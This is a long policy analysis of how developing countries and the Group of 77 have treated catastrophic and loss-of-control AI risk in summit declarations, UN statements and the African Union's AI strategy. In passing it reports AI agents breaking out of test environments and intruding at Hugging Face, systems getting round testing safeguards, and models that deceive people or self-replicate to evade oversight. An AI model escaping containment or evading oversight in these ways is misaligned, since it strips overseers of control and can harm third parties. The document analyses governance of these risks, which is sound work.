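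On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller invited group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten governments, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singapore was the only Group of 77 member among them. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had all signed the declaration about AI's dangers the day before, but none of them took part in this discussion. Later complaints that a few governments and companies were deciding for everyone are quite accurate about that second day.

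### Seoul and Paris

Ministers went further in Seoul. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier models could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised severe risks from models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The statement described loss of control much more plainly than the Bletchley Declaration had, sixteen months before Guatemala raised self-replicating AI in the Security Council. All the Group of 77 members from Bletchley except Brazil supported it.

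The Seoul text is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that developing countries think runaway AI is a fantasy, because India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda accepted a fairly technical description of it. People who discuss these countries' positions tend to cite the Bletchley declaration instead, probably because it came first and contains the word "catastrophic".

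The participants' statement from the Paris summit praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm. It dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability, work and market concentration. France chaired the meeting with India as co-chair and called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the number of signatories to the Paris statement at 61, including India, China and the African Union.

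The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris text. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained, among other things, that the text did not deal adequately with national security. The first summit text to leave out severe risk therefore came from a meeting in a rich country, where the world's leading AI power was openly impatient with the subject. India co-chaired the summit and presumably shared some of the responsibility, but the location makes it harder to blame developing countries for moving the summits away from catastrophe.

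### New Delhi

The New Delhi meeting was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India called it the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A little under half of the countries belong to the Group of 77. Of the Group of 77 members that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria is missing from this list. The total depends on the date, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

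The declaration contains nothing about catastrophe, loss of control or frontier AI. The nearest thing to a warning is a clause in the section on secure and trusted AI, which says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This appears to be a weaker version of a sentence from Bletchley, or at least to reuse its stock phrase. Governments said there that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The newer clause has "security aspects" instead of "risks" and "remains important" instead of "especially urgent".

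More surprisingly, the New Delhi declaration also omits most other harms. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it does not mention bias, privacy or misinformation, although the participants did acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and the need to retrain workers. If developing countries had used New Delhi to put present harms ahead of future catastrophe, we would expect the declaration to discuss those harms. Instead, it sets out a programme for spreading AI, with cheaper access, shared tools and more use in science and public services.

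The silence is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. India's government plainly believes that misinformation exists, yet its declaration covers misinformation no more than it covers runaway AI.

The list of endorsers supports the same conclusion. It includes Britain, which had written the word "catastrophic" into the first declaration, and Finland and Norway, which started an international appeal about frontier AI seven months later, in September. Norway's endorsement in February is therefore unlikely to mean that it had stopped believing in the risk.

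It is not clear who wanted the weaker wording. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before the summit's final text. Its security paragraph is identical to the final one, so the wording was decided before the last round, and the draft does not record which delegations had asked for what. India, as host, had the most influence over the text. The United States was known to dislike the subject, and it endorsed this declaration after refusing the one in Paris. The references to "industry-led voluntary measures" and to policies that "enable innovation" would have suited both the United States and a host looking for investment.

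António Guterres's February speech in New Delhi shows how much the occasion can affect what a leader says about AI risk. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), the UN Secretary-General talked about inequality, bias, child protection and energy use, asked for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, and wanted evidence to replace "hype and fear". He did not mention catastrophe, though by September he was calling runaway AI an existential threat. The OpenAI breakout in July may have made him more worried, but the February speech does not prove that he had rejected the risk.

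### What India has said

India's record starts at Bletchley, where its representative was Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and information technology. He argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on the internet, which led to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation, and he did not want them to repeat this with AI. His examples were harms already familiar from social media, but he was arguing for acting early, which people worried about catastrophe also want.

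A month later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, in New Delhi. He warned that terrorists could get AI tools, which would threaten global security. He thus affirmed a serious risk from misuse but did not say how large it was.

Modi came closest to addressing runaway AI in Paris in February 2025. He acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and answered that nobody except humans holds the key to humanity's future. He may have been politely suggesting that these people were alarmist, or he may have meant that humans are responsible for keeping control, which is close to what the worried people say themselves. Either way, he did not claim that machines could never escape control.

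In September 2026 India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and ways of using them, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. This is a claim about sovereignty and doesn't address catastrophic risk, so it isn't evidence that India accepts or rejects that risk.

India's move from "safety" to "impact" can reasonably be read as a quiet rejection of catastrophic AI risk. India had accepted strong language in Seoul, and as host it could have fought to keep one sentence of it. Instead, it renamed the summit and circulated a text without the word "risk". A government that took the Seoul language seriously would surely have found room for some of it.

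The declaration's near-silence on frontier risk is weaker evidence that India rejects catastrophic risk than it looks, because India was trying to get nearly ninety governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, to endorse one document. A sentence about self-replicating AI could have led the United States to withhold its endorsement, and the absence of the United States had overshadowed the Paris statement a year earlier. The Indian magazine The Week says India "widened the lens" from frontier risk to development. "Widened" is generous, since frontier risk has almost vanished from the text, but it does describe a change in priorities, and nothing in India's public record amounts to a denial of the risk.

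India affirmed in 2023 and 2024 that AI poses severe risks, and it has not withdrawn that statement. Its commitment to acting on those risks looks weak.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, two days before the French meeting in the Security Council. In the full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders say that some AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, and insist that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control".

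They ask three groups to act:

- companies should have safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

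The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the appeal as urging "binding safety measures". The testing the leaders call for would be binding, but they only want to explore an institution, and the appeal itself is not binding.

The leaders do not use the words "catastrophe" or "extinction", and they call the risks "serious", a weaker word than Bletchley's "catastrophic". They are more direct about loss of control. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the purpose as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control. Signing for that purpose suggests that the leaders think AI could get out of control.

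The 22 leaders at the launch came from twenty countries and the European Commission, and included both Finland's president and its prime minister. Five of the countries belong to the Group of 77. Three of them, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich, so William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only leaders from poorer countries in the bloc. Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Moldova, which many people would call developing countries, also joined but are outside the group.

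A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. One more country may have joined, or someone may have counted differently.

| Group of 77 members | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | Call for Control, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
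| Chile, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bahrain, South Africa | No | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the eleven developing countries from Bletchley were missing from the launch, but so were the United States, Britain, France and Japan. A country's absence therefore does not show that it had changed its mind. France had not lost interest, since it was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject. Other governments may have wanted changes to the text or had a competing initiative.

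The large developing countries that did not join the appeal do not seem to have publicly explained why. Jaishankar's defence of national ecosystems and Pakistan's fear that pacing could become gatekeeping would be natural reasons for their countries, but neither minister gave them as reasons for not joining. Pakistan's objection also fits the appeal's text rather badly, because the leaders explicitly say they want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI, and the institution they propose would start from the UN's members.

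Sixteen of the appeal's twenty countries, including Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. That declaration does not mention loss of control, so a classification based on it alone would have listed those three governments as silent on the issue. Seven months later, all three backed the appeal, which raised it.

South Africa is a similar case. Three days after the launch that carried Ramaphosa's name, his foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules for AI, and linked this to the continent's minerals. The two positions are compatible, because a country that has asked for an institution to control frontier AI will naturally want to help run it.

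### After the launch

On 9 November 2026, France collected signatures for another text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Its signatories commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". Only six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

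Bahrain was the only developing country to sign, and its signature helps to classify its position, which the Security Council coverage left unclear. Its foreign minister had joined the Finnish-Norwegian appeal two days before the French meeting in September, and its government then accepted the explicit wording on loss of control in November. Bahrain should count as affirming the risk, regardless of what its delegate said in the Security Council.

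Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados, a developing country, held the Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The participants proposed shared regional pools of specialised AI chips, and the summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

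The initiative Mottley mentioned was probably the Finnish-Norwegian one. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call, though as a Finnish minister she is not the most neutral source. Mottley's summary does not identify which participants wanted what, so we can't use it to add names to the list of supporters. It does show that the head of a developing country's government was willing to report support for controlling frontier AI alongside a request for chips.

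UN Secretary-General Guterres linked the two concerns more closely. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, he calls AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". A government can fear that transfer because power may go to machines or because it will go to companies in California, and it can ask for an international framework for either reason or both.

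### How much a signature proves

India, Kenya and Indonesia each accepted a text that affirms catastrophic AI risk, so it would be unfair to say that any of them has always officially rejected it. The same is true of Nigeria, which agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts. In September 2026, under the same president, Nigeria's vice-president told the General Assembly that the country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia".

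Signatures are limited evidence of what governments believe. None of these declarations is legally binding, and a minister can endorse a warning without giving it any further thought. A signature also may not reflect the views of later governments. Indonesia has changed presidents since Bletchley, and the new government has never had to say whether it agrees with the wording its predecessor endorsed.

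The Bletchley declaration was very easy to sign, and signing came with entry to an important meeting. The New Delhi declaration was even easier to sign, since there was hardly anything in it to object to. Leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal did not gain entry to a meeting by doing so, had their own names put on a public list, and endorsed specific demands, including one for a possible new institution. Ruto and Ramaphosa may have had diplomatic reasons to do Norway and Finland a favour, but their names on that list are still better evidence of concern than their countries' attendance at a summit would be.

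Kenya and South Africa still had to give up little. Neither has a company developing frontier AI, so mandatory testing would fall on American and Chinese firms, while Kenya and South Africa would gain the promised access to expertise and evaluation. A government can sincerely support rules that mainly burden others, but we would learn more if a text required developing countries to give something up, such as the right to run a powerful open model without a licence. No summit has yet proposed such a text.

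## Joint statements of the Group of 77 and General Assembly resolutions on AI

Most developing countries have signed neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. Their recorded positions on AI are mostly collective, expressed in General Assembly resolutions that passed without a vote and in statements that one delegation reads for the whole Group of 77. The resolutions matter partly because they set the topics the Group was later supposed to discuss.

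### What the General Assembly agreed

Governments adopted four main texts on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025.

| Text | Who led the drafting | Purpose | What governments accepted about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Principles for AI that serves development | Badly or maliciously designed AI could widen divides, entrench bias, harm human rights, cause accidents and add to threats from malicious actors |
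| Resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Training, infrastructure and cooperation for developing countries | Chiefly that the gap between countries could widen |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Commitments on technology, including a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | New technologies bring new risks for humanity, some of them not yet fully known |
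| Resolution on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Terms for the two bodies | The Panel must assess risks along with opportunities and impacts |

None of the four contains a warning as plain as Bletchley's. The Compact comes closest, with its reference to "risks for humanity". It passed without a vote, though Argentina, a member of the Group of 77, publicly dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is annexed. A government can accept the phrase without believing in any particular danger, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's dangers are limited to bias and lost jobs. The Panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), quotes the sentence containing the phrase but ends the quotation just before the mention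 of risks.

The two resolutions of 2024 apply only to AI outside the military domain, and the 2025 resolution puts the same limit on the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments dealt with military AI in a separate passage of the Pact for the Future and in a December 2024 resolution. When developing countries affirmed catastrophic risk in the Security Council, they mostly cited weapons. Sierra Leone's worry about nuclear command would have been off topic at the Dialogue, and a delegation that kept to the mandate would not have mentioned nuclear war, whatever it thought of the risk. The exclusion of military AI does not explain why delegations were silent about a commercial AI system that escapes its developers, or about a criminal who uses one to design a pathogen.

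The Assembly also specified that governments would use the Dialogue to hold open discussions "with a view to enabling AI to contribute to" the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to closing digital divides, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. A delegation that treated AI as a development question was therefore acting within the Dialogue's purpose. But the topics also included safe and trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, so any delegation could have raised loss of control under the existing agenda.

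### What the Group said before Geneva

Iraq chaired the Group in 2025 and spoke for it when the Assembly adopted the August resolution. The Group of 77 (2025) warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. This is the UN's term for giving countries the money, training and equipment to do something for themselves. The statement put capacity-building first among the Group's own demands, and the rest were about procedure, such as how governments nominate the Panel's members. A month later, at the launch of the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2025) said it wanted the Panel's advice to help developing countries "manage risks", but it did not name any.

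The statement of 13 January contains the least about risk. In it, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, and expressed concern about missing infrastructure and skills. Neither "risk" nor "safe" occurs in the text. The Group did want AI to be reliable and explainable, and asked for a discussion of its "broader implications", a vague phrase that may or may not include catastrophic risk.

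By April the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had proposed a programme. The Group of 77 (2026) asked them to strengthen its link to development and to add the proposed Global Fund on AI, data centres' use of energy and water, effects on jobs, and the accountability of technology companies. It also wanted to discuss "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council, and asked that governments have more time to question the Panel's scientists.

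The Group was free to add subjects to the programme, and it added sanctions and water use but not loss of control. This is decent evidence about its priorities. However, the programme already had a theme on safe AI, which the Group supported, and its delegates may have thought that theme covered loss of control.

On 8 May the Group of 77 (2026) said AI presents "significant opportunities and profound risks", explaining that it could become a tool for development or "a driver of deeper inequality". The Group also said that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with "systemic risks". In European practice that phrase can cover loss of control over the most powerful models, but the Group went on to mention discrimination, bias and exclusion. Calling the risks "profound" and "systemic" therefore doesn't affirm catastrophic risk. But people who want binding rules for frontier AI also say that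 voluntary approaches are not enough.

Five days later, delegates met to discuss safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Group of 77 (2026) asked that national rules be compatible with each other and respect sovereignty, and it did not want others to "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". It named no danger from an AI system doing something its makers did not intend, and this omission is the hardest to explain away because the meeting was about safety. The group did stress human oversight, "especially in areas that directly affect the rights and well-being" of people, which seems to refer to cases like an official checking an algorithm's decision about a pension. Oversight could also include an engineer trying to stop a runaway agent, but nothing in the text suggests that meaning.

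### The Geneva statement, passage by passage

Uruguay's delegation spoke for the Group of 77 (2026) at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The table follows the order of the text.

| Passage | What the Group said | Position on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Member states have built an "architecture" of resolutions, Panel and Dialogue | Silence |
| The Panel's report | Science confirms that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated and access is unequal | Silence |
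| What AI is | AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" | Priority claim, with no named rival |
| Benefits | AI can improve health, schools and farming if countries have the money, infrastructure and policy space | Silence |
| Who governs | Governance cannot succeed if only the most capable countries shape it | Silence, because the demand for a voice comes with no mention of this risk |
| Four requests | Capacity-building, voluntary financing, a practical Dialogue, a coherent UN | Silence, though the choice shows priorities |
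| The UN's role | The UN is the most legitimate forum, and states keep their sovereignty | Silence |
| Safety | Safe and trustworthy AI is important, and human oversight and safeguards against bias are "essential" | Affirms safety in general, names no catastrophe |
| Closing | Success means that more countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology | Priority claim |

"First and foremost" seems to rank some other concern lower, but the Group never said which. The phrase could mean that AI is a development issue before it is a security issue, or before it is a commercial one. Elsewhere in the speech, the Group calls closing the AI divide "one of the defining objectives" of cooperation, which leaves room for others.

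The closing passage ranks priorities more firmly. If success depends only on whether more countries gain access to AI, a year in which access widened but an AI-designed pathogen killed a million people would count as a success. The drafters obviously did not mean that, but the wording suggests they weren't thinking about catastrophe when they wrote it.

The paragraph on safety comes late and opens with "At the same time". The Group's word "essential" is strong and unconditional, although the next sentence, which begins with "But", asks for support so that all countries can apply the principles. The call for human oversight, like Panama's speech in the Security Council, could come from a fear of runaway AI or of biased software.

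The Group was selective with the United Nations Panel's report, which had come out on 1 July. It said the scientists had confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries", and accurately listed their findings on concentration and unequal access. It did not mention the report's warning that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", or its finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking".

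It also left out findings that would have supported its case for more money. The Panel wrote that the global South is "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to withstand the damage. The Panel also reported that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Even a government that had weighed and dismissed the danger of runaway AI would have had good reason to cite unsafe answers in its own languages. The omission therefore looks more like inattention to safety in general than a considered rejection of catastrophic risk.

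### How 134 governments write one statement

For a Group of 77 joint statement, the chair's delegation or a member that coordinates the subject usually circulates a draft. Other members send changes, the chair sets a deadline, and the text goes out if nobody objects. Kenya represented the Group through eight months of negotiation over the August 2025 General Assembly resolution.

Under this procedure, a sentence is included only if someone proposes it and no one blocks it, so indifference can keep out a sentence about loss of control just as opposition can. The Group told the co-chairs in April that many of its delegations are relatively small, and three diplomats who cover the whole General Assembly are unlikely to spend an afternoon on wording about self-replicating software. Opposition is also possible. China takes part in these texts and is home to some of the world's leading AI developers,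 so it would presumably read any sentence about controlling frontier models carefully.

Old wording is easier for the Group to reuse because members have already agreed to it. In August 2025, under Iraq's chairmanship, the Group ended its statement by promising to keep AI governance "inclusive, development-oriented, and aligned with the aspirations of the Global South". Its statements of January and April 2026 end with the same words. New wording takes time to agree on, and governments received the Panel's report only five days before the Geneva meeting opened. The Group picked out only findings on which it already had a position.

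Members of the Group can add points to its joint statements in their own name. In June, at a session with the Panel, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with the Group's statement and then raised points "which have not been covered yet". India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), also endorsed the joint text in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and added that the Panel should stay firmly within the mandate that governments had given it. A government that aligns itself with a Group statement finds it acceptable, but the statement should not be read as a full list of that government's views.

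The need for consensus does not fully explain why the Group's April statement leaves out loss of control. The statement mentions sanctions, a divisive subject, even though some members are close partners of the United States. A few governments evidently cared enough to insist on including sanctions, and the rest let it pass. If several members had pushed as hard for a sentence on loss of control, they might well have got one.

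The Panel's members are very different people who also had to agree on the report, and they kept the word "catastrophic". Seventeen of the forty come from Group of 77 countries, including Ethiopia, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse every point in the report, so their agreement is not evidence of their governments' views. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. Her reason was that forty people who must agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim. The experts from developing countries evidently found the warning plausible enough to publish.

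### What others said in Geneva

Delegations had been warned about AI's risks. At the Panel's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", and ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes him asking whether the world will govern AI together "or let it govern us". Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, was blunter in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

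The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, has statements by the European Union and 26 countries, 20 of which belong to the Group of 77. None of the 27 speakers described a catastrophe or an AI system escaping control. Germany hoped AI would remain "a tool in human hands", and Italy wondered whether people would govern AI or "end up being governed by it", but neither elaborated.

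Eleven of those 27 had accepted the 2024 Seoul statement, which plainly describes models that evade human oversight. The eleven were Britain, Chile, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, the United States and the EU. None of them repeated that description in Geneva. Britain's minister talked about AI tools in African languages and a maternal health service in Kenya. The Dutch minister talked about interoperability, inclusion and transparency, four months before the Netherlands signed the Paris text that names loss of control. Signing the Seoul statement doesn't prove that a government is worried. But if all eleven governments that had formally recognised the risk said nothing about it in Geneva, the silence of Mozambique or Mali is weak evidence of what they believe.

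At a meeting on development in Geneva, Pakistan's technology minister warned about job losses, biased systems, the extraction of data and new dependencies. Eleven weeks later, its foreign minister asked the Security Council for limits on what AI may become. The OpenAI breakout happened in between and may explain the change, but it is at least as likely that the two ministers raised different concerns because one was speaking about development and the other about security. Most of the developing countries on the list that afternoon in Geneva had sent ministers of communications or digital affairs, who mainly work on broadband and skills.

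A few of them came close to taking a position:

- Indonesia's minister said governance "must go beyond managing risk" and closed with the principle of "capacity before compliance". This is a priority claim about which should come first, help or obligations, and it takes for granted that there are risks to manage.
- Chile's minister wanted governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge", a mild charge of alarmism from a government that had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul.
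- Malawi's minister described an impossible choice, "Accept unacceptable risks or be left behind", without saying what the risks were.
- Bahrain's minister announced exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty on "AI-related risks", also unspecified.

Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, did raise loss of control that afternoon. He warned that companies are using AI to speed up AI development and could lose control as they give it more autonomy. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), a set of notes by an observer, attributes this warning to "several leaders", including the President of Ireland. In the transcript, however, a junior minister speaks for Ireland and does not mention the subject. Readers who rely on the notes would therefore wrongly attribute a campaigner's concern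 to governments.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, used nearly the same wording as the Group. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The centre went a little further on safety by asking that developing countries help set "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". This request suggests that it considers safety work worthwhile, but it did not say which dangers it wanted to evaluate.

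The co-chairs' summary reports where participants agreed. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technologies office (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Risks appear in the first area only as something to weigh against opportunities. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A list of points they agreed on would leave out a warning that only a few participants gave.

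### Low priority or disbelief

The best direct evidence on ranking comes from the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The figures do not separate rich governments from poor ones, and "safety" covers far more than catastrophe. Still, they are consistent with the Group of 77's statements since August 2025, which had all asked for capacity and had not mentioned loss of control, even in a session on safety.

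The Geneva statement of July doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but this is almost no evidence that the Group disbelieves in it. The statement also omits sanctions, job losses, surveillance and the water that data centres use, all of which the Group had raised in the spring, and the Group certainly still saw sanctions as a problem.

None of these governments pushed through a sentence about mass deaths from AI in eleven months, which is a fair argument against widespread alarm among them. But it doesn't show why the subject ranks low. A government may think catastrophe unlikely, or it may think catastrophe quite likely and see nothing that a country without a single large data centre could do about it. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue, told UN News that developing countries have a worst case of their own, in which the AI divide leaves them too far behind to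 catch up. A government can fear both outcomes and mention only the divide in a joint text.

Kenya negotiated the August 2025 resolution on behalf of the Group of 77, with capacity-building as the first demand. A year later, Kenya's president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier AI.

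## African, Latin American, Southeast Asian and BRICS declarations

Regional organisations have fewer governments to satisfy than the Group of 77, and some write much longer documents. The African Union, which has 55 members, has also dealt with AI as both a development organisation and a security organisation. Comparing its texts therefore shows whether the same governments are more likely to mention catastrophe when they discuss growth or when they discuss war.

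### The African Union's strategy

Foreign ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024, two months after Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted the Seoul statement on models that evade human oversight. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and is mostly about growth. According to the strategy, Africa would gain $110 billion to $220 billion if it captured 5% of what the consultancy McKinsey estimates generative AI could add to the world economy each year. The union's infrastructure and energy department led the work, with technical support from UNESCO.

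The drafters list "the main risks" of AI in Africa under four headings, in this order:

- environmental risks: carbon emissions, the fresh water that cools data centres, and electronic waste
- "system-level" risks: bias and discrimination, then loss of privacy
- "structural" risks: wider gender gaps, job losses, the AI divide and infringement of intellectual property
- risks to African values: disinformation and hate speech, manipulated elections, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

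Nothing on this list is catastrophic in the sense of sudden mass death or disruption. The environment comes first, but the order is probably not a ranking, because the executive summary has a different list that starts with bias and discrimination, goes on to job losses, and leaves out the environment.

Language exclusion is not on the list of main risks either, although African speakers at the UN often raise it. Twenty-five pages later, the drafters write that the spread of generative models in English threatens the continent's cultures and linguistic diversity. They recommend investing in language technology for local and indigenous languages. So a problem's absence from the list does not show that the drafters thought it trivial.

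The strategy's discussion of workers is mainly about people who may lose their jobs. It also cites labour protection for gig and platform workers as an example of a possible gap in the law. It does not mention people who label training data or moderate content, the workers speakers usually mean when they complain about labour exploitation in AI.

The document spends two pages on safety and security. It defines a safe and secure system as one that keeps out unauthorised or malicious people, has no data breaches, and whose security failures are found and fixed promptly. This is a definition of cybersecurity, and an AI agent that disobeyed its operators without outside help could meet every condition. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, the definition would have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face but not what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

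The strategy's drafters knew something about the debate on frontier AI, since their list of threats cites an annex to a British government discussion paper on its capabilities and risks. The list includes cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical dangers as generative AI becomes part of infrastructure and military systems. Citing one annex does not prove that anyone had read the rest of the paper, but it makes it less likely that the strategy says almost nothing about catastrophe because the subject had not reached Africa.

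A passage on military AI comes closer to affirming catastrophic risk. In it, the African Union warns of an accident in which a complex system could wrongly predict a conflict and set off a "feedback loop", with each side taking a more threatening posture because the other has. Pakistan and Singapore raised the same sort of danger in the UN Security Council, and both counted as affirming catastrophic risk because they were talking about nuclear weapons. The African Union's passage does not count because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons or suggest how large the war might be.

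### One mention of existential risk

The strategy uses the word "existential" once, on page 58 of 63, where it recommends that the African Union Commission, the union's secretariat, lead Africa's participation in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

It is unclear how much belief in existential risks the recommendation expresses. A debate about such risks could be about whether there are any. "Existential" can also mean little more than "very grave", as it did when António Guterres applied it to inequality, although its place beside "planetary" suggests that the drafters meant something global in scale. The recommendation still rules out outright rejection and counts as a weak affirmation, because an organisation that thought these risks imaginary would hardly ask its secretariat to lead a continent's contribution to discussing them.

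Each set of recommendations comes with a list of practical actions, but none of the actions that follow the existential-risk recommendation is specifically about existential risk. They are a coordination body, training for diplomats, workshops to agree common positions before big events, an online portal of AI meetings, and bids to host some of those meetings. The actions on languages, by contrast, include support for AI in African languages and for digitising languages with little data.

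They all concern participation, because the recommendation belongs to a subsection on getting Africans into global discussions of AI. The drafters complain that developed countries host most of these discussions and that Africa has little presence in them. They blame the cost of travel, poor information about events, a shortage of technical expertise and the brain drain, and observe that experts from Africa are at the centre of the discussions even though the continent has little representation. This is a mild version of the objection about who decides, since the drafters want Africans to take part when others discuss catastrophic risk.

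The strategy also contains proposals that someone worried about frontier AI would welcome. They include a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan "novel, large-scale AI systems", contests for finding biases and high-risk flaws, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and African-led research on long-term risks. The board is a little like the independent evaluation in the Finnish-Norwegian appeal of 2026, but it would see only the projects that researchers submitted, and the companies that build frontier models are outside Africa. The stated reason for the board is the effect of such systems on African societies, which could mean anything from unemployment to disaster.

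According to the strategy, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed a resolution in 2021, two years before Bletchley, that called on states to maintain human control over AI and to treat this as a human rights principle. In a human rights text, though, "human control" most likely means that a person, not a program, should be responsible for a decision.

The drafters suggest that Africa's heritage is less vulnerable to misuse because the continent has only begun to digitise its culture. Two years later, the UN's scientific panel concluded nearly the opposite about misuse in general, finding poorer countries more vulnerable because they have less capacity to withstand the damage.

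### The Kigali declaration

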